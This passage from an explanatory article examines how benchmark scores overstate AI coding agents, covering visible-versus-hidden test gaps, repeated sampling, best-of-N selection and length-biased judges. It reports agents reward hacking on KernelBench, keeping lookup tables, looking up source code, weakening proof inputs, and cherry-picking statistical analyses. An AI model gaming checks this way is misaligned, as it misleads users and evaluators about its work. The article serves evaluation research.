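The gap between visible and hidden scores can shrink without any improvement in the program, because harder visible tests lower the visible score. Only a higher hidden score would show that the agent had written a better program. Suppose a database passes every visible test, each covering a single feature, and 35% of the hidden tests, which combine features. The gap is 65 points. If the visible suite is changed to include equal numbers of both kinds, the same database scores 67.5% on it and the gap halves to 32.5 points, while the hidden score stays at 35%.

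Difficulty probably explains a good part of the size trend. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that stronger models tended to have smaller gaps. Strong and weak models scored nearly the same on the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on the hidden tests. If the gaps came mainly from clever cheating, we would expect stronger models to have larger gaps. It seems more likely that the models made a real attempt but lacked the skill to succeed.

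However, even with a leading model of the time, Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods in the study. Whatever the cause, a buyer who compared models only on visible scores would have seen almost no difference between them.

### Claude's C Compiler

A gap on a large task doesn't show how much of the program works. Zhao and colleagues looked more closely at one large program, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its development relied on the GCC torture suite, more than 900 C programs that compiler developers use to look for faults, and the compiler passes all of them. Zhao and colleagues then ran the finished compiler on SpecBench's tests, which had not been used in its development.

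It passed 97.8% of the visible tests (45 of 46) and 83.3% of the hidden ones (249 of 299), a gap of 14.5 percentage points. Unsupervised agents using AIDE, one of the search methods, had a median gap of 55 points on the same task.

This compiler lost most of its points on the 61 hidden tests that give it an invalid C program. It accepts a `break` statement outside any loop, two variables with the same name in the same scope, and a call that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. Its totals and its pass rate of over 97% on valid programs imply that it rejected only about 11 to 18 of the 61.

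Someone compiling finished, working software would rarely notice this weakness, but it matters more to someone writing new C code, who relies on the compiler to catch these mistakes.

The hidden score of 83.3% also slightly overstates how well the compiler handles new tests, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from the torture suite, which was not new to it. If the compiler passes all 150, it passes 99 of the other 149, or 66%, and the gap roughly doubles to 31 points. The lower score doesn't mean the compiler is worse, because invalid programs make up a larger share of the remaining tests. But it shows that a hidden score depends heavily on who chose the tests and where they came from.

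The 88 hidden tests that combine features in new ways, such as pointer arithmetic on structures inside a loop, are the better evidence that the compiler is real. On the same assumption, it passed at least 81 of them, which a collection of features built in isolation could hardly do.

### MirrorCode

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluation organisation METR, agents must rebuild 25 existing command-line programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. The agent can run the original program on any input and see what it prints. It also has documentation and a set of visible tests, but it cannot read the original source code or use the internet.

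Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average and counts a task as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's exactly on every test. It scores submissions in a separate environment without the original program, so an agent can't submit a wrapper that runs it. Epoch AI also tested whether agents told to cheat could get a high score that way, and none did with the current set-up.

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one unusual case in a command for editing date annotations. This counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule, even though the program is a working copy of gotree for almost any user.

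If Epoch AI hid about a third of gotree's tests, as in the benchmark as a whole, the agent still had roughly 80 visible tests per 1,000 lines, about 70 times as many as in SpecBench's long tasks. The agent could also run the original program to settle any remaining doubt. So a program of this size can score almost perfectly on hidden tests when its builder has that much to check it against. However, MirrorCode's hidden tests are less demanding in one respect, because they come from the same pool as the visible ones, whereas SpecBench's hidden tests are designed to combine features that the visible tests cover separately.

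At the benchmark's launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models could reliably rebuild small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Unsuccessful programs typically passed 90% or more of their tests.

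The original programs are open source, so the models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, the opposite of what one would expect if memorization explained the results. Epoch AI still does not rule out that memorization helped.

The current leaderboard uses different settings, so its scores are not comparable with those from the launch. It omits the small programs, and agents rebuild each of the 15 medium and large ones in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each of the 30 tasks gets three attempts, with limits of 10 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) and seven days, so an attempt like the 19-day one would no longer fit. Dropping the easy programs should lower scores, while the larger token budget may raise them.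 In June 2026, Epoch AI described the benchmark as not fully solved, and stronger models have come out since.

### ProgramBench

Results were far worse on the same kind of task in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026). *ProgramBench* uses 200 open-source programs, including the FFmpeg video tools, the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter. For each program, the agent again gets the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. It may write its version in any language, and it sees none of the tests.

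Yang and colleagues generated those tests by having an agent try many inputs on the original program and record the results. The final set has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. Model-written tests can be nearly worthless. Without quality checks, a dummy program that did none of the work passed 18.5% of them on average. An automatic filter for weak tests cut this to 3.7%, and Yang and colleagues then removed every test that a dummy could pass.

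Even a large number of tests can miss much of a large program. In a sample of 100 tasks, the generated tests had an average line coverage (the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing) of 79.7%, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own test suites. The generated tests covered only 61.6% of the lines in PHP and 46.7% in FFmpeg. An agent could therefore omit the features implemented by the untested lines of FFmpeg and still pass every test.

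None of the nine models in the paper passed every test on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Within a week of the paper's date, its co-author Lieret (2026) announced the first solved task, which GPT-5.5 had completed at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5.5 as well.

Requiring a large program to pass every test is very strict. If a program has an independent 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, it passes all of them about once in 2,300 attempts. At 99.9% per test, it passes them all 46% of the time. Real failures cluster because one missing feature breaks many tests, so the true odds are better. Still, a program can do most of its job and count as unsolved. Yang and colleagues warn against relying on the share of tests passed instead, since even one failed test can indicate a fundamental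 flaw.

Some of the size trend in SpecBench is likely due to large programs being harder to write. Agents in ProgramBench have no visible tests to game, yet all the models scored higher on simple utilities than on complex systems such as FFmpeg and PHP.

Memorization seems to have had a limited effect here too. When Yang and colleagues made the models use a different language from the original, which makes recalled code less useful, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models improved by 4.2% each, and the others barely changed. Internet access was a much bigger problem. In a separate trial, four models were given internet access, and for three of them a panel of judging models flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for cheating, mostly for looking up the source code.

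#### Whether the tests are fair

Some failures on ProgramBench may be due to flaws in the benchmark. The LessWrong post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* describes a task based on seqtk, a computational biology tool, in which the hidden tests use two commands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent, so the agent would have to guess that they exist. Yang and colleagues report that they audited all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented commands. If the post is right, they missed at least one case.

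A commenter on the post had a different worry, that the original program itself fails some of the tests. In one task it failed 79 tests, about a tenth of the total. Yang and colleagues discard such tests, so they do not affect the score.

The post also suggests judging a rebuilt program by whether other software that depends on it still works. Its example is Claude's C Compiler, which people have tested by compiling the Linux kernel and checking whether it runs. This exercises a huge number of feature combinations without anyone having to write tests for them. But the kernel is valid code, so compiling it would not have exposed the compiler's failure to reject invalid programs.

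Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a rebuilt, 50-task version of ProgramBench that tries to fix problems Vetto found when auditing the original. One problem is duplicate tests. If twenty tests check the same behaviour, a program gets credit for it twenty times, and a hard feature with one test hardly counts. Vetto has five models explore each program in up to 15 separate attempts, then merges tests that repeat one another. Other agents try to exploit each task before human reviewers decide whether to accept it. Vetto wants each task to reward partial progress without giving most of its points for copying a program's superficial behaviour.

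### Why one model scored 56% and 0%

Claude Opus 4.7 solved more than half of MirrorCode and none of ProgramBench, although both require the agent to recreate a program that it can run but not read. Some of the gap comes from the different programs in each benchmark. The working conditions also differed a great deal.

| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent could use | About two thirds | None |
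| Limits | 1 billion tokens on small and medium programs, no time limit | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Example of spending by Claude Opus 4.7 | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per task on average |
| Tasks Claude Opus 4.7 solved | 56% | 0% |

In ProgramBench, agents could have kept comparing their programs with the originals for hours, but in 98.1% of runs they submitted their programs before reaching the limits. GPT-5.4 usually wrote nearly all of its code in a single edit, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it.

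In Microsoft's experiment with the data table, Claude also worked much longer with the tests, and it finished the table only when it had them. Visible tests give an agent something to game, but they also seem to keep it working long enough to finish a large program. Removing them all would prevent that gaming but would probably make the agent much less likely to finish. Hiding only some of them, as MirrorCode does, keeps most of the benefit and still catches stored answers.

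### Short programs in a few files

In ProgramBench, agents wrote much less code than people did. Yang and colleagues compared the original programs with 207 submissions that passed at least 75% of their tests. The median submission had 1,173 lines, and the median original had 3,068. Only 15% of the submissions were longer than the program they copied, and these were mostly for smaller tasks.

The submissions also had fewer files, with a median of 3 against 15 for the originals, and most put all or nearly all of their code in a few files at the top level. Programs by the four models that Yang and colleagues examined more closely had 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and the functions were longer. GPT-5.5's single-file data table was arranged the same way, but ProgramBench doesn't require reusable parts, so a single file that behaves correctly gets full marks.

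The short programs may still be complete. Python, the most common choice at 36% of all runs, usually takes fewer lines than the C, Go or Rust of the originals, and an old project may contain code for situations that its documentation never mentions. But a submission that passes 75% of its tests can also be short because it lacks the behaviour that the other 25% check, and the line count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

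## Many attempts and one passing result

Many benchmarks let a system make several attempts at a task and count the task as solved if one of them passes. Even if a check rarely accepts a wrong solution, extra attempts make it much more likely that it will accept one.

### Pass@k

Repeated sampling means giving a model the same task *k* times. The answers differ because language models choose their words partly at random. The usual score is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of the *k* answers passes the tests.

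*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this score for Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the later coding agent. The paper's benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

Making exactly *k* attempts per task gives a noisy result, so Chen and colleagues made a larger number, *n* = 200, and counted the *c* attempts that passed. For each task they then calculated

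pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* are all failures. If 2 of 10 attempts pass, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The obvious shortcut, putting the observed pass rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 49%, and on average it comes out too low.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k scores the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. Someone who wants a working program usually has no such oracle. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the tests determined the choice, but only 44.5% when the choice was the attempt the model gave the highest average probability.

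### When the check accepts wrong programs

Suppose that each attempt at a task is correct with probability *p* and a false pass with probability *f*. Suppose also that the check accepts every correct program and that the attempts are independent. An attempt then fails the check with probability 1 − *p* − *f*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p* − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The reported success is therefore

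*R*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p* − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Now let the system submit the first program that passes. For attempt number *i* to be that program and also be correct, the *i* − 1 attempts before it must fail and attempt *i* must be correct. The probability of this is (1 − *p* − *f*)<sup>*i*−1</sup> × *p*. Adding these probabilities for every *i* from 1 to *k* gives a geometric series, and the true success is

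*T*(*k*) = *p*/(*p* + *f*) × *R*(*k*).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same result holds if the system picks at random from all the passing attempts. It also extends the formula to checks that reject some correct programs.

Take a hard task with *p* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.03:

| Attempts | Reported success | Submitted program is correct | At least one attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
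| 1 | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% | 87% |

The share of passes that are genuine stays at 40%, but the overstatement grows from 3 percentage points to about 60. After 100 attempts, the system has written at least one correct program 87% of the time, but it submits a correct one only 40% of the time, because correct programs and false passes get the same result from the check.

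If a model cannot do the task at all (*p* = 0), true success is zero for any number of attempts, but reported success is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *f* = 0.03, reported success is 3% for one attempt and 95% for 100. For any *f* above zero, it approaches 100% as *k* grows. A smaller *f* only increases the number of attempts needed, which is roughly 3/*f* to reach 95%.

A similar problem occurs in statistics. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), coding agents analysed real data with a placebo treatment, so there was no effect to find. A single test at the usual 5% level should wrongly show an effect about one time in twenty. The agents, which could choose among many analyses, reported a significant effect in nearly 100% of cases. They rarely kept an analysis that gave no significant result. Correcting for this selection reduced the rate of false findings to 5.9% across 102 datasets.

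### Where independence fails

The formula is a reasonable approximation for fresh attempts at a single task. It can be badly wrong when applied to a benchmark's average pass rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model whose attempts at 128 problems from the MATH benchmark are right 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

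Uneven difficulty also makes the share of passes that are false grow with the number of attempts. For example, half of a benchmark's tasks might be easy for a model, with *p* = 0.5 and no false passes, and the other half impossible, with *p* = 0 and *f* = 0.03. With one attempt per task, the model would pass 26.5% of the tasks, and about 6% of those passes would be false. With 100 attempts, it would pass 98%, and nearly half of the passes would be false. The model would pass nearly all the easy tasks within a handful of attempts, so almost every later pass would come from a task it can't do.

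Making the same check again may not help either, because checkers repeat their mistakes. Iyengar used eight language models' existing judgements of answers to MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of just one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes were less alike, and nine judgements raised true success by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

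Failures are also correlated across different models. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, Iyengar counted 26 issues out of 500 that none of 175 submitted systems had resolved. Adding a second model therefore tends to help less than it would if the models' failures were independent.

### The 2024 studies

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated sampling could raise a weak model's score. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench's real GitHub issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system then available solved 43% with a single attempt. On other tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer often kept rising smoothly.

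The comparison of 56% with 43% favors repeated sampling, because the same tests picked the winner out of 250 attempts and graded it. A developer with an unsolved issue doesn't normally have those tests, which arrive with the repair. Brown and colleagues found that repeated sampling helps much less without such a check. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of their best method for picking an answer without an answer key rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

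For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the test suite gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code, so an attempt could pass by luck. Removing those issues left the overall result much the same. In CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, the tests could wrongly reject correct solutions. Of the 122 problems that came with Python solutions labeled correct, 35 had at least one that failed the tests.

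Later that year, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled "Inference Scaling fLaws"), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued against relying on imperfect checks. They let models make many attempts at HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, used the original tests to accept or reject each program, and then ran the accepted programs on much larger test suites. One HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. An incorrect program that converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests because their lists contained only whole numbers.

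The weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong. If only 40% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, it can't match a strong model that gets 45% right on the first attempt, however many attempts the weak model makes. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that couldn't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy for this reason.

Iyengar later reported the apparent opposite, that stronger models more often pass fixed tests with wrong programs. On HumanEval the rate rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The findings can both be true because the rates have different denominators. Suppose a weak model writes 10 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, a strong model writes 85 correct and 15 wrong, and 4 of each model's wrong programs pass. The strong model's wrong programs are much more likely to pass (27% against 4%), presumably because their mistakes are subtler,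 but its passing programs are much less likely to be wrong (4% against 29%). Someone deciding whether to trust a program that has passed needs the second rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a false pass does harm, for example by putting a bug into a product. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a fixed penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though attempts were treated as free. If the penalty is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

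This result depends on the tasks having different difficulties. If *p* and *f* were the same for every task, a pass would have the same average value no matter which attempt produced it, so further attempts would either always help or never help. In the imaginary benchmark of easy and impossible tasks, with a penalty of 4 per false pass, three attempts are best, with an average value of 0.26 per task. A hundred attempts would lose an average of 1.4 per task.

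The best number of attempts varied considerably between models. For some, including Code Llama, the share of false passes rose slowly with more attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when false passes did little harm. The programs were short functions written by models that are now obsolete. The argument about the ceiling still holds for any imperfect check, but the measured rates are weak evidence about current models or large programs.

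### Picking the highest score

A system may also submit the attempt that scores highest with a judge or on a performance test, a method often called "best-of-N". Extra attempts can then reduce the chance of submitting a correct answer, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer that the scorer has badly overrated. This combines regressional Goodhart with the risk that the highest scores are the least trustworthy. Extra attempts can't have this effect with a pass/fail check and a fixed task.

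*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a case in robotics. The robot's model proposes several movements, and a verifier predicts where each would lead and scores it for safety and progress. In one experiment, as the number of proposals rose from 5 to 50, the verifier's score for the chosen movement kept rising while the movement's true score in the simulator fell.

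Iyengar explains mathematically when this happens. As the number of attempts grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of automatic checkers was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the same method was correct about 43% of the time, worse than using a single judgement. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to work out when best-of-N keeps improving and when it turns into reward hacking.

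### Search that builds on earlier attempts

When a search program builds each attempt on earlier versions of the code, the attempts are far from independent, because a trick that raises the visible score can carry over into every later version.

Zhao and colleagues compared three search methods in SpecBench. AIDE grows a tree of programs. At each step it picks a promising one, usually the one with the highest visible score, and drafts a new approach, fixes a fault or improves the existing program. Linear improves one program repeatedly and returns the last version. Autoresearch also improves one program repeatedly but keeps the version with the best visible score so far.

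None of the three search methods was consistently safest. With Codex, AIDE produced the highest hidden scores and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap, and the other two methods had better hidden scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search method matters less than the strength of the model.

More search did not close the gap. Zhao and colleagues measured it at every step, both for typical runs (the average of the middle half) and for the worst tenth. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and it grew in the later steps for Codex and Claude Code. The gap in the worst runs often grew as the search went on. Autoresearch kept the typical gap flatter than the other methods did but didn't remove it.

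The gap can grow even while the program improves, because the hidden score may be rising more slowly than the visible one. The result shows that extra search doesn't make the visible score more trustworthy, but the search may still have been useful.

Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, so they have an interest in how AIDE compares with its rivals. The results don't particularly favour it. An AIDE search threw away the genuine C compiler and kept the lookup table.

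#### Faster kernels and contest programs

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier paper by the same group, studied long searches on tasks where the agent starts with a working program and tries to improve it. The group ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 for 100 steps per task with a tree search.

The KernelBench part has 43 tasks. A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip, such as normalizing the values in one layer of a neural network. The agent could measure how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernel in training a complete model and measured whether training became faster. The other part has ten problems from *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark based on contests for optimization algorithms. The agent saw its score on a limited set of test cases, and the researchers scored its solutions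 on the full hidden set.

In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones, the visible measure improved but the hidden one did not. On KernelBench the problem grew with the length of the search. The share of tasks with a faster kernel was higher than the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100.

As in SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking. Some were clearly exploits or close to it, such as switching off the calculation of gradients, which training needs, or writing a kernel that works only for data of a particular shape. But if an agent honestly doubles the speed of an operation that takes up 2% of training time, training time falls by only 1%. A little measurement noise could hide that improvement, and the study would then count it as reward hacking. *CompoundingKernel* (2026)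 also reports that speedups of this kind "proved easy to inflate", but cites a much lower figure from another benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, which rejected 14.5% of its own agents' submissions as reward hacks.

The researchers also tried self-critique, in which the model reviewed the history of the search at certain points and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, a warning went into its later instructions. The table shows the share of optimizations that improved only the visible measure.

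| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. ALE-Bench results are especially noisy because there are only ten problems. Reviewing each new best score, which seems the most sensible rule, gave the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. Self-critique also did not change the selection rule, so the search still selected for the highest score on the visible measure.

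A later experiment from Weco AI changed the search program itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite another agent's code, and kept a rewrite only if it did better on hidden evaluations. The original agent always worked on improving its highest-scoring program. The final version divided its effort among five general strategies, and its instructions included a reminder that it would be scored on unseen data. On kernel tasks not used to select rewrites, the share of cases with reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, a difference of about nine cases out of 38. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which changes caused the drop, but a search that pursues several approaches seems worth trying.

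Optimizing for a visible score can also work very well on one benchmark and fail on another. In *AgentSWE* (2026), models tried to improve a simple starter agent over several rounds, and the researchers then tested the selected version on held-out tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol made the changes, the agent's score rose from 4 to 35 on BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, but fell by 7.5 and 10.8 points on two other benchmarks. Drops of that size could be chance with so few tasks. Across all 1,225 comparisons, the selected agent did better than the starter in 175, worse in 125 and the same in 925.

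### What a score must disclose

A reported success rate of 99% could come from a model that is nearly always right or from one with *p* = 0.02, *f* = 0.03 and 100 attempts. A reader needs to know how many attempts each task received, how the system chose among them and what the whole procedure cost to tell these apart.

*What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) lists OpenAI's 2026 launch page for GPT-5.6 among the sources for a podcast episode on benchmark cheating, with the description "single model and Ultra configurations". A buyer can't tell from the name alone whether a score from either configuration is comparable to a rival's single attempt. For each configuration, the buyer would need to know how many attempts or parallel agents it used per task, whether the grading tests helped choose the answer, and what each task cost, including discarded work.

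Even a single-attempt score (pass@1) may have been chosen from several runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the many papers that report only pass@1, often from one run, and rarely state the number of runs. It recommends also reporting pass^k, the chance that *all* of *k* attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) is over 99.9%, but its chance of eight successes (pass^8) is about 6%. Pass@8 suits someone who can recognise a good result among eight, while pass^8 suits someone who needs the agent to work every time. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, sets a good example by running each model eight times per task, stating which three runs go into its main average, and reporting pass@k and pass^k for every *k* from 1 to 8.

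The selection rule can matter as much as the number of attempts, as the 77.5% and 44.5% for Codex-S show. What matters most is whether the final grader also chose the program. If a system uses the visible tests to pick one of its 100 attempts and the hidden tests grade only that one, the extra attempts can't inflate the hidden score by giving lucky programs more chances. In the example with *p* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.03, if the hidden suite caught every false pass, the score would be 40%, which is the chance that the user receives a correct program. If the same suite graded all 100 attempts and the benchmark counted any pass, the score would be 87%, which is only the chance that at least one attempt is correct.

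Cost affects how to interpret a comparison between models given different numbers of attempts. In Brown and colleagues' study, one DeepSeek attempt at an issue cost $0.0072, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same agent software cost $0.17. Five DeepSeek attempts cost under four cents per issue and solved 29.6% of the issues, compared with 26.7% for one Claude attempt. But 250 DeepSeek attempts cost about $1.80 per issue, about ten times as much as one Claude attempt. Srikanth and colleagues avoid this imbalance by giving every agent the same dollar budget for each task, covering both the model's fees and the cost of running its code.

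Disclosure also matters to researchers who design agents. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) warns that a gain that seems to come from a cleverer design may come entirely from more search. The same agents with the same tools score higher if someone runs them several times and keeps the best result. A fair test of a new design would give the old one the same number of attempts.

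### When many attempts are worth making

If the check never accepts a wrong answer, *f* is zero and the reported success rate equals the true success rate. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt then has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. People do the same thing when they try several ideas and keep the one that demonstrably works.

A check is worth improving even if it can't be made perfect. With *p* = 0.02 and 100 attempts, lowering the rate of false passes from 3% to 0.1% reduces the reported success rate from 99% to 88% but raises the true success rate from 40% to 84%.

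Rejecting some correct answers usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the system can try again unless it is limited to one attempt. Iyengar found that letting a model accept or reject an agent's single repair lowered the share of SWE-bench issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected repairs were correct.

The visible score can also be a good guide when it measures the same thing as the hidden one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents built predictive models. The researchers picked the finished attempt that scored best on data the agents had used, then tested it on held-back data. Choosing directly on the held-back data would have improved the result by at most 0.00005 on average, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Making three attempts instead of one improved the typical result by 0.0081, and making ten improved it by 0.0136.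 Search also worked in *ALE-Bench*, where one contest program that an agent found by tree search scored high enough to have placed fifth in the original human contest.

Mathematical proof comes closest to a perfect check. In a language such as Lean, a proof checker verifies every step, so a wrong proof doesn't pass, no matter how many attempts a model makes. Brown and colleagues found that with enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could prove more theorems in Lean than GPT-4o did with one attempt per theorem.

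Proofs about programs need more care, because someone has to write down what the program should do. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna made four attempts at each of 31 tasks under the ordinary rules of the programming language. The grader accepted 107 of the 124 attempts, and every task had at least one accepted proof. But across the wider experiment, some attempts restricted the program's input so that its loop never ran, which makes it easy to prove something about the loop. Another problem was that 28 attempts made without the researchers' guidance added forbidden material to the file containing the claims. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but the grader also has to check that it proves the original claim.

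## Long answers and graders that reward length

A person or a model has to grade ordinary prose, such as a medical answer or a research report, and these graders often give a longer answer more credit than it deserves. Prose has no equivalent of a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its length.

### How free text gets a score

Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also describes judges that score a single answer, sometimes with a reference solution provided.

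People can compare the answers instead. On Chatbot Arena, a website that Zheng and colleagues introduced, a visitor asks two anonymous models a question and votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players.

A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. A judging model checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the share of available points that the answer earns.

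When a grader compares two answers, the longer one can look more thorough, especially if the grader can't check the facts. A rubric that gives points for correct claims but doesn't deduct any for errors also favors long answers, because an extra guess can raise the score but can't lower it. Suppose a question asks for possible causes of chest pain, and the rubric gives one point for each of ten causes. A focused answer names five of them, makes no mistakes, and scores 5. A long answer names nine but also makes twenty wrong claims, and it scores 9. The long answer wins easily, even though more than two thirds of its claims are wrong and a patient couldn't tell which.

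### The repetitive-list test and AlpacaEval

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges would reward text that adds nothing. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. These models are long obsolete, but the test design is still good because the longer answer is clearly no better.

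AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, had the same weakness. It compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that one sentence in the prompt could change the win rate substantially. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. It fell to 22.9% when they told the model to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

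Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction).

The model term represents how good the model is relative to its opponent. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. For example, if the model term is 0.1, the length term 0.5 and the instruction term zero, the correction lowers the predicted win rate from 65% to 52%.

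The correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's swing from 41 points to 10, with corrected win rates of 41.9% for the concise prompt and 51.6% for the detailed one. It had much less effect on some other models. An older GPT-4's swing shrank only from 14 points to 12, with win rates ranging from 9.4% to 23.2% before the correction and from 21.6% to 33.8% after it. Part of the remaining swing may be fair, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

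The correction also changed the order of the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while a fine-tuned Mistral model from Snorkel, whose answers were nearly twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The new ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, and the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard for judging a length correction, because its voters like long answers too.

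### Style control on Chatbot Arena

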